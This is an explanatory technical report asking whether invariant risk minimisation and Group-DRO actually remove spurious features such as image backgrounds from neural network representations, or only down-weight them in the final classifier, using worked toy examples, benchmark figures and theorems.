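# Do IRM and Group-DRO remove spurious correlations from learned representations?

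## Spurious features, representations and what removal would mean

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO) are methods for training neural networks on data that contain misleading, or spurious, correlations. For example, a network trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels may rely on the landscape, because most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. It then fails on a cow at the beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this example to motivate IRM, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data. Group-DRO trains the network to improve on the kind of example where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how to apply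 it to large networks. IRM in particular is meant to do more than improve predictions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes it as a search for an internal representation that discards spurious correlations, and gives background colour as an example of what the representation might discard.

When IRM and Group-DRO succeed, they mostly do so by making the network's final classifier give the spurious feature less weight. The feature can usually still be read from the learned representation. IRM can in principle remove it, but the proofs rest on assumptions that ordinary network training rarely meets.

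### Basic terms

A classifier assigns a label y, such as "cow", to an input x, such as a photograph. The standard way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

θ̂ = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. The training objective is to minimize the average loss, so any regularity that lowers this average is worth exploiting, whether it is lasting or an accident of data collection.

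The network has two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)). The larger part, φ, consists of all the layers except the last and turns the input into a vector of numbers, the representation. The last layer, h, is the head. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the total. The head's only input is the representation, but it need not use all of it.

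A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions the model must later handle. A core feature keeps its relation to the label across those conditions. For a model that recognises cows in images, grass is a spurious feature and the animal's shape is a core one. The distinction depends on what the model is for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) discusses using film genre to predict a review's rating, which may be reasonable in one application and a nuisance in another, and leaves the analyst to decide which applies.

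A spurious feature predicts the label for most training examples, so a model that relies on it can have high average accuracy while doing badly on the rest. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy). IRM instead needs training data divided into environments that differ in how strongly the spurious feature is related to the label.

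### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image collections. Sagawa and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between water and land, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

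CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The correlation occurs naturally in the data, with women shown in 94% of the blond training images. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give the size of each training group in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
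|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

In Waterbirds, bird type and background nearly determine each other. In CelebA, by contrast, blond hair strongly predicts that the person is a woman, but non-blond hair carries almost no information about gender, since 52% of non-blond images show women.

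Using ERM with standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

A network can score low on the worst group even when it has learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ERM model on Waterbirds that got 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained without any backgrounds. On the original images, the background had outweighed the bird in the network's predictions. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy a good deal without improving the network's representation of birds or weakening its representation of water.

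### Three meanings of "removed"

The claim that training has removed the background from a Waterbirds model is ambiguous between at least three claims.

The weakest sense of removal is that the background is *unused*, meaning that the prediction no longer depends on it. Veitch and colleagues formalize this as counterfactual invariance. Let A be the attribute, and let X(a) be the input as it would have been with A set to a and everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every pair of values a and a′. In Waterbirds, one would test this by pasting the same gull onto an ocean and onto a forest and checking that the prediction doesn't change. Such pairs seldom exist outside artificial data, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. One is that the prediction is independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. The same paper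 proves that counterfactual invariance implies this independence when the label causes the features, and not the other way round. High worst-group accuracy is a cruder sign, and neither sign proves invariance.

A different claim is that the background is *unreadable*, meaning that a simple classifier (a probe) trained on the frozen representation predicts the attribute no better than a guess made without the representation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from representations, defines this precisely for linear classifiers. A representation linearly guards an attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the mean representation is the same for every value of the attribute. In this case, images with water and images with land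 must have the same average vector.

The two sets of vectors can have equal averages and still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe can detect. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear head on a guarded representation cannot leak the attribute. It also proves that the predictions of a linear head with more classes can reveal the attribute completely.

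Finally, the background may be *absent given the label*. The representation then has the same distribution on every background among waterbirds alone, and likewise among landbirds alone (φ(X) ⊥ A | Y). *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) calls this class-conditional invariance and distinguishes it from marginal invariance, φ(X) ⊥ A, which requires the same distribution across backgrounds without regard to the type of bird. If the background is absent given the label, any classifier trained on the representation, linear or not, will make predictions that are independent of the background among birds of the same type.

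### Why the label has to be known

The requirement must include "given the label", because anything that predicts the label also predicts whatever is correlated with the label.

An ideal Waterbirds representation could be a single number, computed from the bird alone, that is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. A probe could still use it to predict the background. Predicting water for 1 and land for 0 would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%), while always predicting land would be right for 74%. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of inference imputation. They reserve the term conditional leakage for what the representation reveals about the attribute, here the background, beyond what the label does.

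Making the background unreadable anyway would require changing the ideal number. That number averages 0.85 over the training images with water, where 1,057 of 1,241 show waterbirds, and 0.02 over those with land, where 56 of 3,554 do. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The only way to equalize them while still distinguishing the two types of bird is to shift the number with the background to cancel the gap, which makes it depend on the background among birds of the same type. He and colleagues prove more generally that if a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal for the label can be linearly guarded both overall and within each label.

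Removing a spurious feature from a representation can greatly reduce accuracy. Parikh and colleagues use a known bound: if a classifier gives each answer equally often in two groups of examples, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in how common the label is. For the Waterbirds training images, grouped by background, that difference is about 84 percentage points. If the representation carried no information about the background, the two error rates of any head would therefore add up to at least that much. The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split, and nearly all of them may fall in one group. For example, a head that always answers "landbird" is wrong on 85% of the images with water and 2% of those with land.

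On the test images, backgrounds are balanced within each type of bird, so the same ideal number carries no information about them and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Whether an attribute is readable thus depends on the evaluation data as well as the model, as Parikh and colleagues stress. A successful probe is much easier to interpret on balanced data, because the label cannot explain its success. A failed probe is weaker evidence, even on balanced data. In an example from He and colleagues, a label and an attribute are independent fair coin flips, and the representation records only whether the two differ. No classifier can infer the attribute from this representation alone, but anyone who also knows the label can work it out with certainty.

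In CelebA, women are the majority in both the blond and the non-blond training images, so the best guess of gender from hair colour alone is always "woman". This guess is right for 58% of the images, which is no better than guessing without knowing the hair colour. A gender probe that scores far above 58% on similar data must therefore be using information other than the hair-colour label.

### A head with a zero weight

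A classifier can leave a feature unused even though the feature can still be read from the representation, including among examples with the same label. In a toy network, the representation has two entries, c and s, each +1 or −1. The entry c is +1 when the bird looks like a waterbird, and s is +1 when the background is water. The head computes w_c·c + w_s·s and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. If w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, changing the background flips s but not the prediction, so the head doesn't use the background. But a probe with weights 0 on c and 1 on s still predicts the background without error, even when the data includes only waterbirds.

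Suppose somebody fits a new head to the same two numbers on biased training data. The two types of bird are equally common, c is right for 90% of the images in every group, and s agrees with the label for 95% of the images. The best linear head weights each entry by its log-odds of being right, which are ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for c and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for s, so its prediction follows the background whenever the two disagree. The new head is right for 95% of the training images but for none of the waterbirds on land, whereas the old head was right for 90% of the images in every group.

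Something close to the first half of this story has happened with real text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear head on the 768 numbers it computes for each text. They planted shortcuts in three data sets, in three ways each, fitted one head with ERM and another with IRM, and tested both on texts in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gap came when the task was to tell thrillers from romances and the shortcut was an inserted word; ERM got 14.7% and IRM 72.8%.

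Both heads received identical representations, so the whole gain came from the weights. The ERM head's failure also shows that a linear classifier could detect the inserted word from those 768 numbers, so the word was available to the IRM head too. The IRM head did not always ignore the shortcut completely. In a further test with actors' names planted in film reviews, a strongly penalised IRM head still scored 72.6% when the name agreed with the sentiment and 67.1% when it contradicted it, against 87.0% and 57.4% for ERM. The encoder was frozen, a limitation noted in the paper, so IRM could not change the representation. The experiment shows that predictions can improve without removal, but not what IRM does to a representation it can change.

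### Where the difference matters in practice

If nobody changes a model's head after deployment, it may be enough that the model doesn't use the spurious feature. But training a large network is expensive, so people often keep the representation and fit a new head for a new task or newer data. If those data contain the old correlation, the new head can learn it, as in the toy example.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested a Group-DRO model on CelebA that reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its representation and fitted a new head on the original, unbalanced training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got from an ERM model's representation. The protection that Group-DRO gave to blond men therefore did not carry over to the new head. A separate probe recovered gender from the Group-DRO representation with 92.5% accuracy,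 which hair colour could not explain. Deng and colleagues caution that neither result shows that the original head used gender.

The spurious attribute may also be something that people have reason to keep private. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify gender from photographs of faces and then tried to infer race from its last-layer representation. They were correct for 62% of the faces, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Accuracy barely changed when every face in the training set was of the same race. The network encoded race even though race was almost uncorrelated with gender in these data and so was of little use for the task. This gives reason to doubt that a feature will disappear merely because a training objective has stopped rewarding its use.

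Hospitals face a version of this problem when they share representations of medical images instead of the images. A study by He and colleagues uses chest X-rays that a hospital might release in this form so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Some of the images show a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube in their data, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, so the diagnosis partly reveals whether a tube is present. No change to the vectors can prevent this while keeping them useful for diagnosis. The hospital can try to limit how much more the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Training a classifier head to ignore the tube does not help, because the recipient gets the vectors and can train any classifier on them.

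## What the IRM and Group-DRO objectives ask of a network

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower an objective, so it directly favors removing a spurious feature from a representation only if the feature's presence there raises that objective. IRMv1, the version of IRM used in practice, and Group-DRO both compute their objectives from the network's outputs. A network that keeps the spurious feature in its hidden layers but gives it no weight in the head therefore has the same objective value as one that has erased it. IRM as first defined is stricter, and in a simple case it does require the representation to exclude the feature.

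### An example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. A core feature C, also ±1, agrees with the label for 75% of examples. A spurious feature S agrees with it for 90% of examples in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2. The environments are the same size, and C and S are independent among examples with the same label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* uses this set-up as a two-bit model of Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from red and green handwritten digits. C stands for the digit's shape and S for its colour.

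The network outputs a logit f, whose sign gives the predicted label and whose magnitude indicates confidence. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y·f)), which is small when f has the right sign and a large magnitude. As in the toy network of the previous section, the best weight for each feature is the log-odds that the feature is right. For C this is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both environments. For S it is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in environment 1 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in environment 2.

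ERM pools the two environments. In the pooled data, S matches the label 85% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. This exceeds the weight on C, so the prediction follows S whenever the two features disagree. The ERM model is therefore right on exactly the examples where S matches the label.

### IRM as first defined

Statisticians had already looked for input variables whose relation to a target stays the same across data sources. That approach suits tables of meaningful measurements better than photographs, in which no single pixel is a plausible cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn a representation with the same property. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, they posed this problem:

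minimise over φ and h: Σₑ Rᵉ(h∘φ)

subject to: h ∈ arg min over h̄ of Rᵉ(h̄∘φ), for every training environment e

IRM is an optimization problem with two levels. The outer level minimizes total loss over a representation φ and a shared head h. The inner level requires that, with φ fixed, no other head has a lower loss than h in any environment.

For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of the representation must be the same in every environment. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) writes it as Y ⊥ E | φ(X), which means that once the representation φ(X) is known, the environment E gives no further information about the label Y.

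The pair (C, S) fails this condition. When C = −1 and S = +1, the probability that the label is +1 is 75% in environment 1 and 57% in environment 2, so no single head can be best in both. S by itself also fails, because it matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, but C by itself meets the condition.

The only other kinds of representation computed from C and S that pass are a constant and the product C·S, which records whether the two features agree and carries no information about the label by itself. With either one, the head can do no better than a 50% guess, so C gives a lower loss. If φ has only these two features to use, solving the original problem exactly therefore removes S in the strongest sense set out earlier, that S is absent given the label.

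This removal depends on the correlation between S and the label varying across environments. If S agreed with the label 90% of the time in both environments, the same head on (C, S) would be optimal in both, and IRM would keep S because using it lowers the loss. The definition also doesn't specify where the network divides into φ and h. If the division comes just before the final classifier, the last hidden layer may lack S, but earlier layers may still contain it.

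### IRMv1

The original problem is hard to solve, because every change to φ means finding the best head again in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in several steps. They replaced the constraint with a penalty for violating it, and they restricted the head to linear functions. They then observed that the representation can absorb any invertible change to the head, so the head need not be trained at all. Finally, they proved that for linear predictors a head consisting of one fixed number is enough. The result is IRMv1:

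minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole network, including what this report calls the head, and it outputs the logit. The multiplier w on that logit is fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether scaling all the logits slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. λ weights this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

For the logit (ln 3)·C, the derivative in either environment is

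ln 3 × (−0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.

The penalty for (ln 3)·C is therefore zero. For the pooled ERM logit, the derivative is about −0.058 in environment 1, where the model is underconfident, and +0.058 in environment 2, where it is overconfident. The penalty is the sum of their squares, which is only 0.0067. ERM's total loss over the two environments is 0.71, compared with 1.12 for (ln 3)·C, so the ERM logit has the lower IRMv1 objective unless λ exceeds about 62.

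The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a small regression problem gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that there was no known principled way to choose λ. However large λ is, adding a small enough weight on S to (ln 3)·C still lowers the total objective, because the loss falls in proportion to that weight while the penalty grows only with its square. This fits the earlier experiment in which Grunenwald and colleagues found that a strongly penalised IRM head still made some use of actors' names.

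Suppose now that the last hidden layer contains both C and S, and the final classifier gives them weights of ln 3 and 0. The logit is then (ln 3)·C and the IRMv1 penalty is zero, even though the hidden layer, (C, S), fails IRM's original condition. IRMv1 constrains the logit as its "representation", so S can remain in the hidden layer if the final layer multiplies it by zero.

Zero penalty is a weak requirement even for the logit. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that predictors that are not invariant can have zero penalty when the head is restricted to linear functions, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this occurs for logits that use S when the two features have other strengths.

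A penalty on the whole head would be stricter. In the network just described, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on S is −0.30 in environment 1 and −0.225 in environment 2, because a new head could lower the loss in both by using S. The squares of these derivatives add up to 0.14, so having S in the last hidden layer would raise the penalty. But training could reduce the penalty by shrinking S. If the layer held S at a hundredth of its original size, the penalty would fall by a factor of 10,000, yet a probe could read S as easily as before by using a larger weight.

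Arjovsky and colleagues also considered measuring the distance between the shared head and the best head for each environment. As a spurious entry shrinks, the best head gives it a larger weight, so the distance grows, then drops suddenly to zero when the entry vanishes. They rejected the measure because this jump makes it hard to optimise. But it has an advantage for removing S, because it penalises even a faint copy heavily.

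### Group-DRO

IRM requires a record of which environment each training example came from, but nobody has to identify the spurious feature. Group-DRO requires the group of each training example, which usually means labelling the spurious attribute. The group is not an input to the network, so it isn't needed when the model is used.

The method minimises the average loss of the group with the highest loss:

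minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. Earlier researchers had used this objective for changes in label frequencies and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks and gave a more stable way to optimise it. They rewrote the maximum using weights q_g that are non-negative and add up to 1:

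minimise over θ, maximise over q: Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

The two problems are equivalent because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. In practice the algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

1. Draw a group g at random, then an example from that group, and compute the loss ℓ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
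4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

Group-DRO increases the weight of groups with high losses, so they have more influence on the next update to the network. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is empirical.

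In the example, the four combinations of y and S form the groups. Under the pooled ERM model, the average loss is 0.15 in the two groups where S matches the label and 1.52 in the two where it doesn't. Suppose all four group weights start at 0.25 and each is updated once using its group's average loss, with an unrealistically large step size of 1. Each mismatched group then has a weight of 0.40, and each matched group has 0.10. The mismatched examples, which make up 15% of the data, now have 80% of the weight.

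A model fitted fully to those weights would rely on S in the opposite direction. The matched groups would then have the higher loss and regain weight. The weights balance when each kind of group has half the total, and S then carries no information about the label.

That balance point is also the Group-DRO solution. The worst group's loss can't be lower than the average of the four group losses. The logit (ln 3)·C minimises that average, which is the loss on data where S is unrelated to the label. This logit has the same loss, 0.56, in all four groups, so no other logit can have a lower worst-group loss. IRMv1's solution approaches the same logit as λ grows.

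| | Pooled ERM | Group-DRO, and IRMv1 as λ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.10·C + 1.73·S | 1.10·C |
| Accuracy in environment 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy in environment 2 | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy where S matches the label | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy where S does not match | 0% | 75% |
| Loss where S matches the label | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Loss where S does not match | 1.52 | 0.56 |
| Total IRMv1 penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.0067 | 0 |

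Group-DRO's result depends on the choice of groups. If the two environments served as the groups, environment 2 would have the higher loss, and the model that minimises the loss there gives S a weight of ln 4. That model would still follow S over C and score 0% where S and the label disagree. Arjovsky and colleagues make the more general point that, under standard conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss leads to a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' losses. S remains informative in any mixture of these two environments, because it is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

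Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Group-DRO protects against any change in group proportions, but assumes that the examples within each group look the same in use as in training. This assumption is least safe for small groups, whose few training examples may not be typical.

A large network can also satisfy the objective by memorising the training set, because a network that fits every example almost perfectly has almost no loss in any group, whatever features it uses. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where Group-DRO with standard settings reached the same 41.1% worst-group test accuracy as ERM. They got much better results when they limited how closely the network could fit the training data, either by penalising large weights more strongly or by stopping training early.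 They also tried adding K/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and K is a constant, to give small groups more weight in training.

All of these changes affect which outputs the network learns for the training examples, but none of them measures whether S is present in a hidden layer.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The IRMv1 and Group-DRO objectives depend on a network only through its logits. Two networks that compute the same logit for every input therefore have the same IRMv1 loss and penalty, and the same loss in every group. The last hidden layer of one may contain only C, while that of the other also contains S, which the output layer gives zero weight. A penalty on large weights could distinguish the two networks, but it is not specific to spurious features.

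Fitting a new head on the original unbalanced data would distinguish the two networks. As in the earlier toy example, the new head could rely on S again only if the hidden layer still holds S. To penalise S in the representation, an objective needs a term computed from the representation. Deng and colleagues tried a term that penalises the distance between the average representations of images with the same label but different values of the attribute.

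The people who developed these methods have described their aims more ambitiously. Arjovsky and colleagues write in their theory of IRM that a representation has to discard the unstable variable and keep the stable one to generalise to new environments. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's creators, restated the purpose in November 2026, saying that a predictor should rely only on correlations that hold across environments and discard the rest as spurious. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group-DRO can prevent models from learning spurious correlations that the user specifies in advance.

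The original definition of IRM can fairly be read as removing S from the representation, since it excludes S from φ in the two-feature example. That reading doesn't apply to the last hidden layer of a network trained with IRMv1. Lopez-Paz's wording also allows for a network that keeps S but doesn't rely on it, and he acknowledges that IRMv1 is an approximation and that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM was limited. The conclusion about Group-DRO is based on worst-group accuracy, which is convincing evidence about the correlation between S and the predicted label but can't show whether the network still represents S.

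### Could training remove the feature anyway?

An objective that doesn't require removing S may still lead to it. While the head uses S, gradient descent can reduce S's influence on the logit by lowering the head's weight on S or by weakening S in the hidden layer.

A small linear model shows what determines the outcome. Let u be the strength of S in the hidden layer and v the head's weight on it, so that S contributes u·v·S to the logit. Each gradient step changes u by some multiple of v, and v by the same multiple of u. If the steps are small, u² and v² therefore change by the same amount, so u² − v² stays constant throughout training. This holds for any objective computed from the logit, including IRMv1 and Group-DRO.

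Suppose training starts with a strong feature and a small head weight, u = 1 and v = 0.1. If it ends with S having no influence on the logit, then v = 0 and u = √0.99 ≈ 0.995. The hidden layer still encodes S at almost its original strength, even if the network relied heavily on S during training. But if u and v start out equal, both end at zero, so S disappears from the hidden layer too. The same happens to S if v starts out larger than u, except that the head keeps a nonzero weight on a hidden entry that is now zero.

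The first case resembles fine-tuning, where a new head with small weights is added to a network that already detects many features. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and language models. The equal case is closer to training a network from scratch with small initial weights. Removal as a side effect is therefore more plausible in small networks trained from scratch than in fine-tuned ones. This is only suggestive, because real networks are nonlinear and spread a feature over many entries that also serve other purposes.

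Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, gives another reason to expect some removal. It shrinks any weight that nothing else sustains, including the weights that compute an unused S. The speed depends on the training settings. In the standard Waterbirds run by Sagawa and colleagues, a weight affected only by the penalty would shrink by only 1 or 2%. That run used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum of 0.9, and 300 passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 11,000 updates.

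Their stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.00001, would reduce the same weight to between a tenth and a third of its size over the same number of updates. S would be weaker but still readable. In practice, the network may use the weights that detect water, because telling the background apart from the bird could help it find the bird.

In the two-feature example, Group-DRO learns the same logit that ERM would learn on data where S is unrelated to the label. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex problems in general, the Group-DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. This equivalence can fail for networks, but it is a reason to ask whether ERM discards features that don't help with its task. It did not do so in Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier, which still encoded race. Once the head has stopped using S,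 Group-DRO does nothing more to remove S from the hidden layers.

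## Theorems on when IRM finds the invariant features

In the two-feature example, solving the original IRM problem removes S from the representation. Two environments are enough because the example has only one spurious feature. Real images have many spurious features, and some combination of them may relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. The IRM constraint doesn't exclude such a combination.

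### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM finds the invariant features in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. The core features z_c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c, which is the same in every environment. The d_e spurious features z_e follow a Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which can differ between environments. The input x is a function of both sets of features, and one can in principle recover them from x. Training data are unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling.

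If the input is a linear function of the features and the representation is linear too, the representation has the form A·z_c + B·z_e. Let E be the number of training environments. The theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_e, then outside degenerate cases every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero head has B = 0.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation with B ≠ 0 satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the core features alone.

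The first part describes removal in the strongest sense, because the representation then depends only on z_c, which is independent of z_e given the label.

An example with two spurious features shows why the second part holds. Suppose each feature has variance 1, and their means are 1.5y and 0.5y in environment 1, and 0.5y and 1.5y in environment 2. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so a representation that includes the sum satisfies the constraint. Because the sum has the same distribution in both environments, even an unrestricted head would use it in the same way, so the problem does not come from the approximations in IRMv1.

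We now add one core feature with mean y and variance 1. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier on each representation, both in training and in a new environment where the spurious means are −1.5 and −0.5.

| Representation | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of spurious features | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

All three satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest training loss. A third training environment would rule out the sum unless its two means also added to 2. In general, a combination p of the spurious features satisfies the constraint if p·μ_e = σ_e²·c for some number c that is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and there are d_e + 1 unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists when E ≤ d_e.

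Arjovsky and colleagues proved an earlier theorem of this kind for linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that it requires more than d_e + d_e/d_c environments when the representation consists of exactly the d_c core features. With 10 core features and 100 spurious ones (d_c = 10, d_e = 100), this is more than 110 environments, compared with more than 100 under the newer theorem. Both numbers are far above the two environments in Colored MNIST.

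Fewer environments can suffice when the input takes only finitely many values. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves that almost any two are then enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the original constraint in every environment, provided that the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever distinguishes the environments. An analytic function's values over a small range determine its values everywhere. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the relation between a feature and the label could change unpredictably outside the range covered in training.

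### A representation that changes outside the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear representation that nearly satisfies the constraint but still fails. They draw a ball around each point y·μ_e, where the spurious features of the training environments are centred. The representation outputs only z_c inside the balls and both z_c and z_e outside them. Its head is the one ERM would fit to z_c and z_e together.

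In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, so a ball of slightly larger radius contains almost all of them. With variance 1 and balls of radius √(ε·d_e), the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most exp(−d_e·min(ε−1, (ε−1)²)/8). For d_e = 100 and ε = 2, this is about 4 in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that fraction, so keeping z_e in the representation adds very little to the objective.

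In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the balls, nearly every input falls outside them, where the model predicts exactly as ERM would. If the spurious correlation is also reversed strongly enough, and the training environments resemble each other, the error rate can exceed 97%.

A probe tested on data from the training environments would recover almost nothing about the spurious features beyond what the label implies, but the representation would contain them in full on other data. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find this representation. A network is unlikely to learn such an exact switch, since hardly any training examples would push it to do so, but the objective doesn't constrain what the network computes outside the balls.

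### What IRMv1 accepts as invariant

IRMv1 can fail even with a single spurious feature and many environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this by changing the strengths of C and S. C now agrees with the label for 90% of examples, and S for 80% in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label. Each predictor below outputs a positive number when C = +1, and flipping the signs of both C and S flips the sign of its output. Two numbers therefore describe each predictor, its outputs for S = +1 and S = -1 when C = +1.

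| | Output for C = +1, S = +1 | Output for C = +1, S = −1 | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Loss when S is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as first defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on S more than ERM does, and has a higher loss when the correlation reverses. This happens because of the penalty, which is zero in an environment when the average of f·(f − y) is zero, where f is the output. This condition is one equation in the two outputs, a and b, and it depends on the environment only through the rate at which S is right. The equation is linear in that rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two different rates satisfies it at all of them, and adding environments doesn't help.

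Solving the equations gives two kinds of predictor. In the first kind, a and b are equal, and both are 0 or both are 0.8. In the second kind, a + b = 1.25, with one of them 0.96 and the other 0.29. Predictors of the second kind use S, and they exist only if C is right for at least about 85% of examples. In the original Colored MNIST, C is right for 75%, which is why IRMv1 finds the intended solution there. If C were right for 90% of examples, IRMv1 would choose the intended solution only if S were right for no more than about 71% of the training examples on average.

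This failure is more serious than leaving an unused S in a hidden layer, because the prediction depends on S. In networks trained on Colored MNIST images with these strengths, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM but not clearly worse.

### When the core feature determines the label

If C is instead always right, the pair (C, S) satisfies even the original IRM constraint, however many environments there are, because once C is known, neither S nor the environment adds any information about the label. In the earlier example, IRM excluded S only because C was wrong for a quarter of the examples, so S could still help predict the label.

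*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls core features of this kind fully informative. It argues that most data sets labelled by people have them, because the annotator looks at the object and ignores the background. Waterbirds has them, since the bird in the picture determines the label. On such data, satisfying the IRM constraint does not guarantee that the representation excludes the background.

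Using S is not always harmful. When both features are ±1, the sign of C + 0.9·S is right for every example because C outweighs S. It can be wrong if S takes a value never seen in training, such as −2. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers, assuming that the core features are bounded and leave a gap between the two classes. If new environments contain only combinations of feature values that occurred in training, ERM and IRM both generalise, even with solutions that use spurious features. If the spurious features can go beyond their training range, both fail.

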